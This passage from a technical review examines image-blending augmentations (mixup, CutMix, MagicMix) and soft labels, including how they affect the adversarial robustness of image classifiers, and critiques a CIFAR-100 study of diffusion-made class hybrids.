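| Euclidean, with superclasses | 53.2% | 38.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% |
| Euclidean, best tuned version | 57.7% | 39.9% | 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Hyperbolic, with superclasses | 62.1% | 42.7% | 71.7% | 57.1% |

Training on superclasses raised superclass robustness by 8.2 points without any hyperbolic geometry. Adding the geometry raised it by another 1.8 points and made a larger difference for base classes. Anyone mainly concerned with severe mistakes could therefore get most of the benefit from the simpler model without the geometry. On base classes, the full method was only slightly more robust than the best competing defence, with 44.3% accuracy against 43.9% under a 20-step PGD attack. Training with five different hierarchies raised its accuracy to 45.4%.

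Dong and colleagues also assigned 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to random superclasses. ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.6% to 43.1%, compared with 39.1% for TeCoA. This removed about a quarter of the gain over TeCoA, which suggests that the method benefits from correct relations between classes and not just from having groups. They expect a fully random hierarchy to work about as well as none, but they did not test one. In some of the experiments described earlier, shuffled hierarchies did worse than no hierarchy.

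The limit of 1/255 is much smaller than the 8/255 common in work on CIFAR. When the attack grew to 4/255 without retraining, average accuracy under PGD fell to 9.9%. Superclass accuracy, like group accuracy, can rise simply because the model makes fewer mistakes. Dong and colleagues don't report how severe the remaining mistakes are, and readers can't calculate this from the base-class and superclass scores because those come from separate attacks.

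## How are blended images of two classes made and labelled?

The training methods described so far change the loss, the labels or the attack, but each training image still shows only one class. Blending combines two training images, or an image and a text prompt, into a new image, which can give classes that look different some shared features. Most blending methods are designed only to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, and they differ in what they combine and how they label the result.

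### Averaging and pasting

The simplest blend averages two photographs pixel by pixel. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random and average both the images and their labels with the same weight $\lambda$:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j\qquad\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Blending a rose image and a bus image with a weight of $\lambda=0.7$ on the rose gives a strong rose with a faint bus over it, labelled 0.7 "rose" and 0.3 "bus". Each pair gets a new $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. At $\alpha=1$, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, nearly all values lie close to 0 or 1, so training approaches ordinary training on unblended images.

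Mixup lowered a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-100 from 25.6% to 21.1%. On CIFAR-10, averaging the images and averaging the labels both helped. The error was 5.5% with ordinary training, 5.2% when only the images were averaged and the label came from the image with more weight, and 4.2% with full mixup. When each image's partner had to come from its 200 nearest neighbours, the error was 5.0%, so random pairs, most of them unrelated, worked better than pairs of similar images.

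CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, write this with a mask $M$, which is 1 where the first image stays and 0 where the second replaces it:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B\qquad\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the share of the area that the first image keeps. If a 16 by 16 patch from a picture of a bus covers part of a 32 by 32 picture of a rose, then $\lambda$ is 0.75 and the label is 0.75 "rose" and 0.25 "bus". Unlike an average, the result shows both pictures at full contrast. But area is only a rough guide to content, because the patch might contain only the sky above the bus.

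Yun and colleagues also tried other labels for the same pictures, using a large network on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No blending | 16.45% |
| CutMix, label weighted by area | 14.47% |
| CutMix, label always half and half | 15.17% |
| CutMix, label of the larger part only | 15.89% |

A fixed half-and-half label gave up about a third of the improvement. It was still better than naming only one of the two classes.

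### Blends that keep one class

SciMix, the method of Sun, Masson and colleagues (2022), in *Swapping Semantic Contents for Mixing Images*, puts the object from one image into the setting of another. One network, $E_c$, extracts the features that a classifier uses to recognise the object, and a second, $E_r$, extracts everything else. A generator $G$ then builds a picture from the two lists of features:

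$$x_h=G\big(E_c(x_1),\,E_r(x_2)\big)$$

On photographs of house numbers, for example, the hybrid shows the digit from $x_1$ with the colours and background of $x_2$. Its label is the class of $x_1$, its semantic parent. Sun and colleagues discard any hybrid that their classifier assigns to a different class, then train a new classifier on the remaining hybrids. The training target for each hybrid is mostly the new classifier's own output for $x_1$, with a small fixed weight on its output for $x_2$ because the separation is imperfect.

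With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images and many unlabelled ones, SciMix raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.0%, while CutMix lowered it to 55.0%. "Semantic" here means whatever a classifier uses to tell the classes apart, which can be purely visual. SciMix trains a classifier to ignore the setting, which could weaken accidental links between, for example, deer and forests, but it doesn't make two classes more alike.

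Other methods blend an image with an altered version of itself. *DiffuseMix* (Islam, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024) uses text prompts and a diffusion model, a type of image generator explained below, to alter the image. It then combines the two versions and overlays a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The result keeps the original image's label.

*InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) alters only the most prominent patches of an image. A generative model changes a patch's texture, lighting or style, and a pretrained classifier checks that the patch still shows the right class. The method then adds fractal texture, rotates the prominent part of the patch, blurs the rest, enlarges the patch to the size of the image and averages it with the original. The label again names one class. But the full training recipe also draws at random from mixup, CutMix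 and a related method, so some training images do combine two classes, which makes it harder to attribute any improvement to the edited patches alone.

### From butterfly to couch

*MagicMix* (Liew, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses a pretrained diffusion model to try to produce a single object that is partly one class and partly another, which none of the blends above does.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During its training, a program adds random noise to a picture $x_0$ in $T$ small steps, until only noise remains. After $t$ steps the picture is

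$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\alpha_t$ shrinks with each step and $\sigma_t$ grows. The model learns to go back one step at a time, guided by a text description. To create a new picture, it starts from pure noise and takes all $T$ steps back. The layout, the main shapes and the broad colours emerge first, and the details that identify the object come later.

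MagicMix uses this order to take the layout from a photograph and the content from a text prompt. One of the hybrids that Abreu and colleagues made for their regrouped CIFAR-100 classes starts from a butterfly and has "couch" as its prompt. It takes three stages:

1. Add noise to the butterfly up to step $0.6T$, and keep the less noisy versions down to step $0.3T$. At $0.6T$ the fine details, such as the antennae, have disappeared, but the rough shape and colours of the wings remain.
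2. From $0.6T$ to $0.3T$, let the model remove one step of noise as if a couch were hidden beneath it. After every step, average the result with the version of the butterfly that has the same amount of noise.
3. From $0.3T$ to the end, remove the remaining noise using only the prompt "couch", so that the model can fill in details such as fabric and cushions.

If this works, the result is a couch with something of the butterfly's outline and colouring. The averaging in the second stage follows the formula

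$$\hat x_{k-1}=v\,\hat x'_{k-1}+(1-v)\,x_{k-1}$$

Here $\hat x'_{k-1}$ is the model's step towards the couch, $x_{k-1}$ is the noisy butterfly, and $v$ is the mix factor. At $v=1$ the butterfly serves only as the starting point. A smaller $v$ restores more of its layout after each step. (In practice the model works on a compressed form of the image and not directly on its pixels.)

Liew and colleagues show the effect of $v$ by mixing a corgi with a coffee machine. At $v=1$ they got a coffee machine with the dog's colours and rough shape but little else. At 0.5 or 0.6 the two blended well. At 0.4 or below, the dog dominated and the only new object was a coffee cup. A value as low as 0.1 can be enough to blend a corgi with a husky. Liew and colleagues say the best value depends on how similar the two concepts are in meaning. Visual similarity seems a better explanation, because the model only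 has to change the eyes and fur texture to turn a corgi into a husky.

The amount of noise matters for the same reason. In a test with $v=1$, starting from $0.4T$ gave the corgi a husky's eyes and fur texture, but features of the coffee machine appeared only when starting from $0.6T$. More noise gives the prompt more influence but destroys more of the original picture, so a hybrid of two unlike classes keeps little of the original beyond shape and colour.

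MagicMix fails to merge two things that have no similarity in shape and places them side by side instead. "Van" and "cat" produced a cat riding a van, and a corgi mixed with a toilet roll became a painting of a corgi on the roll. Much like a CutMix image, these pictures contain two intact objects rather than one with features of both. This is a serious concern for any attempt to blend classes chosen because they look different.

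Mixup's $\lambda$ is the exact share of one image in the blend, but the mix factor $v$ is not, because the model repeats the averaging many times, alters the picture between the averages and at the end uses only the prompt. So there is no obvious way to calculate the label from $v$. Abreu and colleagues used mix factors of 0.50 and 0.75 and gave all their hybrids the same label, half the original class and half the prompted one.

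### The lowest loss on a half-and-half label

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a network gives to "butterfly" and "couch" for a hybrid of the two. With half of the label on each class, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\tfrac12\ln p_A-\tfrac12\ln p_B=-\tfrac12\ln(p_A\,p_B)$$

Probability on any third class only raises the loss, so at the minimum $p_B=1-p_A$. The product $p_A(1-p_A)$ is largest at $p_A=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac14$. The lowest possible loss is therefore

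$$-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac14=\ln 2\approx 0.693$$

| Butterfly | Couch | All other classes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.916 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.204 |

A network that confidently classifies the hybrid as a butterfly has a much higher loss than one that gives the two classes equal probability. The loss can fall to zero with an ordinary label, but never on these images. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) notes the same property for mixup, where a network is close to the best solution only when its loss is near this higher minimum. For two classes and a $\lambda$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the minimum averages 0.5.

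The gradient of the loss shows what such a label does to the class weights. Suppose the hybrid has features $h$ and the network gives all its probability to the two classes. One training step of size $\eta$ changes their weights by

$$\Delta w_A=\eta\big(\tfrac12-p_A\big)h\qquad\qquad \Delta w_B=\eta\big(\tfrac12-p_B\big)h$$

To a first approximation, the product of the two lists of weights then changes by

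$$\Delta\big(w_A^\top w_B\big)\approx\eta\,\big(p_A-\tfrac12\big)\,(z_A-z_B)$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the class scores. The class with the higher score also has the higher probability, so the change is never negative. The hybrid pulls the weights of "butterfly" and "couch" towards each other until the two scores are equal. The same calculation for a correctly classified butterfly with the usual label gives a change of $-\eta\,p_B\,(z_A-z_B)$, which pushes them apart.

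This calculation does not depend on how the image was made. An evenly weighted mixup image would have the same effect on the last layer, and so would an unaltered butterfly image with a label split equally between the two classes. If the class weights are more similar after training, that is therefore not evidence that the hybrid images themselves mattered.

### What the blends teach a classifier

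Averaging images and labels trains the network to change its output at a constant rate along the straight line from one image to another. Zhang and colleagues tested this at points between pairs of CIFAR-10 images. The network trained with mixup predicted a class other than the two in the pair less often than an ordinary network, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

A model may not be able to match mixup's averaged labels, which follow a straight line between the original labels, without fitting the original data less well. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example with one input, $x$, and a yes-or-no answer. In the training data, the answer is "yes" a quarter of the time at $x=-1$ and three quarters of the time at $x=1$. A logistic model, whose probability follows an S-shaped curve, can match both frequencies exactly.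 At $x=0.5$ it then gives "yes" a probability of 0.634, whereas mixup's averaged labels imply 0.625. Mixup therefore flattens the whole curve a little, and the model no longer matches the frequencies at the two original points. A large network can shape its output more flexibly, so the conflict may matter less there.

The straight-line requirement also covers very few of the directions open to an attacker, because most directions do not lead towards another photograph. In the directions it does cover, a small perturbation would only slightly change the output of a network that had learned mixup's rule perfectly. If two CIFAR-100 images differ by 0.25 in each of their 3,072 values, their l2 distance is 13.9. A perturbation of length 1 towards the other image then covers only 7% of the way, and the network would still give the original class a probability of 0.93.

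Ordinary mixup pairs images at random, so it also provides no information about which classes belong together. Semantic hybrids can provide this information if they cover only chosen pairs, such as butterfly and couch but never butterfly and bee. Mixup restricted to the same pairs would also provide it.

A good hybrid adds a picture in a region where the classes had no examples with shared features. A couch with a wing-like back can activate the network's features for wings and for upholstery in one coherent object. This gives the network visible evidence to connect with both labels, unlike a photograph of an ordinary couch. Averaging a photograph from each class leaves the wings and upholstery faint and overlapping.

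However, generated images often have a recognisable style, and the network could learn to output "half butterfly, half couch" whenever it detects that style, without changing how it treats real photographs. Yang and colleagues' networks, described earlier, kept the classes within a pair separate even when both had the same label, so a network may well keep hybrids separate from their parent classes too.

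### Attacks on networks trained with blends

Early tests suggested that blending could make networks more robust without the extra computation that adversarial training requires. Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks with one-step FGSM and a ten-step version, changing each pixel value by at most 4. They computed the perturbations on either the tested network or a separate, ordinary one.

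| Attack | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| One step, computed on the tested network | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| Ten steps, computed on the tested network | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| One step, computed on another network | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Ten steps, computed on another network | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Nearly all the benefit against a direct attack disappeared when the attacker took ten steps. The mixup network's five most probable classes then omitted the true class 95.8% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary network's (93.4%). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither network withstands this attack, although their summary calls mixup networks significantly more robust. Mixup helped more against perturbations made using another ordinary network, but this may be partly because a mixup network resembles that network less than a second ordinary network does.

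The evidence for CutMix is even weaker, because Yun and colleagues tested it only against one-step FGSM. Accuracy under this attack was 8.2% for an ordinary ImageNet network, 24.4% with mixup and 31.0% with CutMix. Given mixup's results under a ten-step attack, these figures can't establish that CutMix makes a network robust.

In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) noticed that earlier studies had almost always combined blending with classical augmentation, such as flips and rotations. To separate the effects, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each method alone and with classical augmentation added. They varied the share of altered training images from 10% to 100%, repeated each run three times and attacked the networks with PGD.

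Used alone, mixup and CutMix made the networks clearly less robust than training with no augmentation, and the harm grew with the share of blended images. CutMix reduced robustness even though it improved accuracy on unaltered images. When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues added flips, rotations and colour changes, both methods did better than no augmentation. They conclude that blending improves robustness only when combined with classical augmentation.

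In their own summary of the results, they describe the improvement from classical augmentation alone as significant, but the improvement from classical augmentation with mixup or CutMix as only slight. The blends therefore seem to have reduced the benefit of the flips, rotations and colour changes.

The attacks in this study were very small, with an l-infinity limit of 1/255 or an l2 limit of 0.1. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose sizes just large enough to reveal differences between the networks. The results show that blending can harm robustness even against attacks this small. They don't show which wrong classes the attacks produce, or how the networks would compare at the more usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, where probably none of them would resist.

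To explain the harm, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues compared augmented images with two sets of pictures, one built to contain mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them. Mixup and CutMix images were closer to the non-robust set than images from any other method tested. The team also added random noise of a fixed size to images and counted how often the prediction changed. Predictions changed more often in networks that were more vulnerable to attack. Both findings are correlations, so they suggest an explanation without confirming it.

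Papers on newer methods still claim robustness. Islam, Zaheer and colleagues list it among the strengths of DiffuseMix, and Islam, Mahmood and colleagues say that InstructMixup outperforms nine other methods on adversarially perturbed images, among other tests. Their mathematical analysis covers the directions in which InstructMixup edits an image, but an attacker isn't limited to those directions, so the analysis can't guarantee robustness. Given the experience with mixup, such claims should carry little weight unless they hold up against strong attacks with many steps, including attacks on networks trained without classical augmentation.

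### Corruptions are a different test

Some of the confusion comes from using "robustness" for two different properties. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, define corruptions as visible distortions from poor imaging conditions . They don't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker usually computes a perturbation for a particular network. The two scores also have different forms:

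$$\text{corruptions: }\;\mathbb E_{c}\big[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{attacks: }\;P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for all }\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\big)$$

Corruption robustness is an average over types of corruption, while adversarial robustness depends on the worst permitted perturbation. If a network recognises a rose under 18 of 19 corruptions, that image scores about 95% for corruption robustness. A single successful adversarial perturbation reduces the image's adversarial score to zero. Blending could therefore help with corruptions, by exposing a network to more varied pictures, without protecting it against an attacker.

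Even for corruptions, the evidence on blending depends on the test. Yun and colleagues tested CutMix on images with parts blanked out and images blended from two classes, but not on noise or blur, and say that it improves robustness to "input corruptions". CutMix did much better than ordinary training when part of the image was missing, a condition similar to its training images. Mixup helped only marginally. In their overview, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues include an earlier study by Hendrycks and colleagues, which found that CutMix made networks less robust to corruptions.

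## Do hybrids of unlike-looking classes bring those classes closer under attack?

Abreu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on hybrid images to impose class relations that photographs don't show, then attacked the networks to test whether they had learned those relations. Under attack, networks trained with hybrids made more of their mistakes within the imposed groups and fewer between classes that look alike. The experiment can't separate the effect of the hybrid images from that of their labels.

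The poor results that Bertinetto and colleagues got with a shuffled hierarchy prompted this study. Abreu and colleagues had asked at the end of their 2022 paper whether their method would work with arbitrary relations. They presented the new study as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and call the findings promising first results.

### Twenty-five classes, regrouped

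They took five of CIFAR-100's official groups whose members look alike, and built five new groups, each with one class from every original group. The columns below are the original, visual groups and the rows are the new "semantic" groups.

| | Vehicles | Insects | Flowers | Carnivores | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Bicycle | Bee | Orchid | Bear | Bed |
| **B** | Bus | Beetle | Poppy | Leopard | Chair |
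| **C** | Motorcycle | Butterfly | Rose | Lion | Couch |
| **D** | Pickup truck | Caterpillar | Sunflower | Tiger | Table |
| **E** | Train | Cockroach | Tulip | Wolf | Wardrobe |

The rows seem to follow alphabetical order within each column, so they are arbitrary. They stand in for relations that matter to some application but can't be seen in a picture, such as which household objects are safe for children.

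Every class shares its row with four partners and its column with four look-alikes, which leaves 16 other classes. A tulip's partners are the wardrobe, the cockroach, the wolf and the train. A few partners appear in the same photographs, such as butterflies and roses, but butterflies also appear with poppies, which are in another row. The 16 other classes are therefore a fair comparison for the four partners.

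### Five networks

For each training photograph, Abreu and colleagues made one hybrid towards each of its class's four partners with MagicMix, which takes the layout from a photograph and the content from a text prompt. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if they used them all, 12,500 photographs gave 50,000 hybrids at each of two mix factors, 0.50 and 0.75. The hybrids cover only 50 of the 300 possible class pairs, with 500 hybrids in each direction at each mix factor.

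For each photograph used in training, Abreu and colleagues added a hybrid with a probability of 25% or 50%. They chose the hybrid at random from those made from photographs of the same class, and always labelled it as half the original class and half the prompted one. They trained one network for each combination of the two probabilities and the two mix factors, and compared these four with a standard network trained on photographs alone. All five were ResNet-50s trained for 100 passes through the data, with random cropping and flipping.

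At the 50% setting, each pass added about 6,250 hybrids, so each of the 50,000 hybrids appeared about 12 times during training. These networks also saw 50% more images than the standard network.

The attack was untargeted PGD with an l2 limit, which Abreu and colleagues increased step by step. Their text doesn't state the limits or the number of PGD steps, and it mentions no repeated training runs. They show the results as curves and give no table of values, so only the direction of the differences can be reported here:

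- **Mistakes within the semantic group.** Under attack, the four networks trained with hybrids had a considerably higher share than the standard network. The network with the 50% probability and the 0.75 mix factor did best at every perturbation size above zero. On unaltered images, it was close to the standard network.
- **Mistakes within the visual group.** The networks trained with hybrids had a lower share, so they confused tulips with roses less often relative to their other mistakes.
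- **Accuracy.** The networks trained with hybrids were more accurate at every perturbation size above zero, both for single classes and for semantic groups. On unaltered images, the best of them improved on the standard network only marginally.

Abreu and colleagues conclude that the hybrids help group the features of semantically related classes, and that some of this alignment remains even under the largest perturbations.

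### How much would scattered mistakes explain?

If a network picked its wrong answers at random, 4 of every 24 mistakes, or 16.7%, would fall in the semantic group, and the same share would fall in the visual group. Abreu and colleagues don't mention this chance level, but it is important for reading their curves, because an ordinary network should start well below it for the semantic groups and well above it for the visual ones.

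The figures from Ma and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their ordinary network, trained on 25 CIFAR-100 classes in five official groups, kept 66% of its mistakes under attack within the group. If the other 34% spread evenly over the 20 remaining classes, the four semantic partners would receive a fifth of them, or about 7% of all mistakes. (Their classes may not be the same 25, and their attack used the l-infinity norm, so the standard network here could differ.)

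Now suppose that some change in training makes half of the mistakes random, without bringing any two classes closer:

| | Semantic group | Visual group | Other 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for an ordinary network | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Half of the mistakes made random | 12% | 41% | 47% |
| All mistakes random | 17% | 17% | 67% |

The semantic share rises and the visual share falls, as in the experiment. A higher semantic share is therefore weak evidence by itself, at least while it stays below 16.7%.

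A better test is to compare each partner with each of the 16 other classes. Let $S$ be the share of mistakes in the semantic group and $V$ the share in the visual group. The average partner attracts more mistakes than the average unrelated class when

$$\frac{S}{4}>\frac{1-S-V}{16},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad 5S+V>1$$

All three rows of the table add up to 1, apart from rounding. A total clearly above 1 for the networks trained with hybrids, but not for the standard network, would rule out random scattering and show that training had linked the partners in some way, though not that the pictures were responsible. Both shares are in the published curves, so anyone with the underlying numbers could check the totals in minutes.

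### What the labels could do by themselves

Let $q$ be the probability of adding a hybrid. For each photograph of a tulip, training then includes an average of $q$ tulip hybrids, which put half of their label on "tulip" and the other half on one of the four partners. Averaged over the photographs and the hybrids made from them, the label is

$$\text{tulip: }\;\frac{1+q/2}{1+q}\qquad\qquad\text{each partner: }\;\frac{q/8}{1+q}$$

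| | $q=0.25$ | $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| The class itself | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| Each of its four partners | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Each of the other 20 classes | 0 | 0 |

The averages are the same if one sorts the hybrids by the prompted class instead of the photographed one.

Suppose a network can't tell hybrids from photographs and gives this average label to every tulip. The difference between two class scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so at $q=0.5$ the gap between "tulip" and "wardrobe" would be $\ln(0.833/0.042)$, or about 3.0. Ordinary training has no such stopping point and keeps rewarding the network for widening the gap.

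The gap to "rose" depends on the picture. For a typical tulip the network might give "rose" a probability of only 0.001, which is a gap of 6.7. In terms of scores, the wardrobe is then much easier to reach than the rose. For an odd tulip that could pass for a rose, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.3, a gap of 0.7, and the rose is closer. (Scores are only part of the distance to a boundary.)

So from the labels alone, we would expect more mistakes within the semantic group and fewer within the visual group once an attack reaches typical images. We would expect little change on clean images, where most mistakes are on atypical images. Abreu and colleagues found this pattern.

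This reasoning assumes that what the network learns from hybrids carries over to photographs. It may not, if the network can recognise generated images by their style. Abreu and colleagues presumably had to enlarge the small CIFAR-100 images for the diffusion model and then shrink the results, which could leave traces. The higher semantic share on attacked photographs suggests that some of the learning does carry over, unless the increase is just scattering.

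The design has one partial control, since the two mix factors change the pictures but not the labels. With a 50% chance of a hybrid, the network with the 0.75 factor did better than the one with 0.50. If that difference is reliable, the pictures affect performance.

This still doesn't favour the blending explanation much. A mix factor of 0.75 leaves less of the original photograph than 0.50. If a hybrid of a butterfly and a couch looks almost entirely like a couch, it has few butterfly features for the network to connect with couches. It is then effectively a picture of a couch with half its label on "butterfly", which is close to changing the labels alone. If shared features brought the classes closer, we would expect the most even blend to work best, but nobody has measured which mix factor blends a butterfly and a couch most evenly.

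### Why clean images hardly changed

Abreu and colleagues suggest that the difference on unaltered images is small because CIFAR-100 is simple enough that networks fail only on difficult examples, with unusual or misleading features. Stronger perturbations make the networks fail on ordinary examples too, and the learned relations can become visible in those errors.

This is plausible, and it fits the label explanation equally well. A tulip that looks like a rose will be mistaken for a rose regardless of what the network has learned about wardrobes. One could test the account by separating the attacked images the network had misclassified before the attack from those it had classified correctly. If Abreu and colleagues are right, the extra semantic mistakes should come almost entirely from the images it had classified correctly.

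Chance may also hide a small difference on clean images. The 25 classes have 2,500 test images, so a network with 85% accuracy would make only 375 mistakes. A true share of 7% would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points when an attack succeeds on nearly every image.

Bertinetto and colleagues' shuffled hierarchy failed on clean images, and hybrids brought no clear improvement there either. Soft labels from a shuffled hierarchy would quite possibly also have steered mistakes under attack, but no one tested this. The new result therefore doesn't show that hybrids overcome the limit Bertinetto and colleagues found.

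### The missing controls

Six more comparisons would help decide between these explanations. In the table, "semantic share" is the share of mistakes that stay within the semantic group.

| Control | Would support Abreu and colleagues | Would undermine them |
|---|---|---|
| The same average labels on unaltered photographs | The semantic share rises much less than with hybrids | It rises about as much |
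| Mixup of photographs within each semantic group | MagicMix hybrids raise the share more | Mixup does as well |
| Hybrids between classes in different rows | Mistakes follow the new pairs, and the share for the old rows stays low | The share for the old rows rises anyway |
| Several training runs per network | The difference is larger than the variation between runs | It falls within that variation |
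| Stronger attacks | The higher share and accuracy persist | They disappear |
| An adversarially trained network | Its semantic share stays near the standard network's | It rises as it does with hybrids |

The first of these is the most important and takes the least work, since it needs no image generator. Each tulip photograph would get a label of 0.833 for "tulip" and 0.042 for each partner. A closer match would leave the labels of two thirds of the photographs unchanged and split each remaining label between "tulip" and one partner.

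The nearest published work is *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023), which adds semantic information to ordinary labels without changing the images. Networks trained this way were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and the paper also reports results on generalisation to broader groups and on how well the features cluster. But it used real taxonomies, in which meaning and appearance mostly agree, and left adversarial attacks to later work. Abreu and colleagues tried split labels on attacked images in 2022 and found only a slight benefit, but they also used classes related in WordNet.

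A good result from mixup would weaken the case for hybrids less than a good result from labels alone. It would mean that the pictures need to contain some of both classes, but that a diffusion model adds nothing over a plain average despite using more compute. Hybrids might still bring unlike-looking classes closer, though not for the reason that makes MagicMix attractive.

### Would the gains survive a stronger attack?

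Soft labels can make a network look robust when it isn't. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, studied label smoothing, which takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. The true class keeps

$$1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

On CIFAR-100, this change alone raised accuracy under PGD from 0.03% to 34.23%, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed (81.10% and 80.50%). On CIFAR-10, they compared a network trained with $\alpha=0.9$ with an adversarially trained one under a series of attacks. All attacks had an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

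| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| MultiTargeted, which aims at a different wrong class on each restart | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| One of AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| ODI, which restarts from 20 more varied starting points | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

The other attacks show that successful perturbations against label smoothing existed for almost every image, but PGD failed to find them. Testing with PGD alone would therefore make label smoothing seem far better than adversarial training. Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing leads gradient attacks into poor local solutions. Larger steps and new starting points helped the attacker, but taking more steps of a smaller size did not.

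*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a related problem in adversarially trained networks. Label smoothing during adversarial training can mask the gradient an attacker needs, which again makes the network seem more robust to PGD than it is.

Label smoothing with $K=25$ leaves a class 0.833 of its label, the share it keeps in the hybrids, when $\alpha$ is about 0.17. Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect on CIFAR-10 only when $\alpha$ was above 0.3, so a collapse as dramatic as theirs seems unlikely for the hybrids. But that threshold comes from another dataset and another kind of perturbation, and hybrid labels are spread unevenly, with each partner getting six times as much of the label as it would under label smoothing. The text doesn't give the attack settings, so the higher accuracy under PGD is not yet good evidence of robustness.

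Poor gradients might distort the semantic share more than accuracy, because they could lead PGD past the nearest wrong class to a partner, which the labels made the most probable alternative. DeepFool or targeted attacks would reveal this. Another useful check would be to attack all five networks with perturbations computed on a separate, ordinary network. Label smoothing failed this check badly.

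### Unrelated hybrids, repeated runs and a robust baseline

Hybrids may improve a classifier regardless of how the blended classes are related. *Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents Diff-Mix, a method that turns photographs of one class into pictures of another while keeping most of the background. On the bird dataset CUB, accuracy rose steadily as the starting photographs for each target class were drawn from a larger number of other classes. The improvement seems to have come from this variety rather than from a careful choice of which classes to blend.

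They attribute the benefit to weaker links between classes and backgrounds. They tested this on pictures of birds pasted into new scenes. For waterbirds on land, accuracy was 56.7% without extra images and 63.2% with Diff-Mix.

The hybrids in the regrouped experiment could have a similar effect. Classes that look alike often share backgrounds, and Tian and colleagues found that far fewer attacked cat images were misclassified as dogs once the backgrounds were white. A network that relies less on backgrounds might make fewer mistakes within the visual group even if it learned nothing about the semantic groups. The comparison is imperfect because Diff-Mix usually gives most of the label to the new foreground class, whereas half-and-half labels still tie the old background to the old class.

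Hybrids between classes in different rows would therefore be informative. One could create a second arbitrary grouping that separates all classes grouped together in the first, make hybrids for the second, and measure the share of mistakes that stay within a group under each grouping. If the hybrids convey relations between particular classes, only the share for the second grouping should rise. If they just scatter mistakes or weaken the role of backgrounds, both shares should rise by about the same amount.

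The control would also help explain the gain in accuracy. Islam and colleagues claim that DiffuseMix improves adversarial robustness even though each of its images keeps a single label, so higher accuracy under attack need not depend on any relation between classes. The small gain on clean images may simply come from the additional training images.

Repeated runs matter because there seems to be only one network per setting. Even if hybrids had no effect, the standard network would come last of the five about one time in five. Results at neighbouring perturbation sizes add little independent confirmation, since they come from the same network and test images. Abreu and colleagues describe the difference as considerable, and the four networks trained with hybrids agree, but nobody can judge its size without knowing how much two standard networks differ. Three to five runs of each would be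 enough for a first estimate.

An adversarially trained network would provide a baseline for the accuracy figures, since a gain of a few points means little if adversarial training would give thirty. It would also show how the semantic share changes when a network becomes more robust for reasons unrelated to the groups. In Ma and colleagues' figures for 25 classes, adversarial training lowered the share of attacked mistakes within the visual group from 66% to 61%. If the remaining mistakes were spread evenly over the other classes, the semantic share would rise only from about 7% to 8%. A much larger rise with hybrids, at the same error rate, would be hard to attribute to general robustness.

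In 2022, Abreu and colleagues reduced the severity of mistakes only when the final stage of training let the network use non-robust features. A further test would be to train on hybrids and attacked images together, to see whether the hybrids' effect also depends on such features. If the hybrids work through visible shared features, such as a couch back shaped like a wing, their effect should survive adversarial training. If the effect disappears, the relation between the classes probably depends on faint patterns or on the last layer's weights.

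### Since 2023

No one appears to have published a replication or extension of the experiment. Abreu and colleagues proposed trying a more complex dataset with more ambiguous images, and replacing the arbitrary relations with ones from a real application. Later work has mostly used diffusion hybrids for other purposes, such as improving accuracy or making confidence more trustworthy, but it suggests that the fixed half-and-half label was a poor choice.

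Wang and colleagues compared several rules for labelling their hybrids. If $s$ is the strength of the edit, from 0 to 1, the target class receives

$$s^{\gamma}$$

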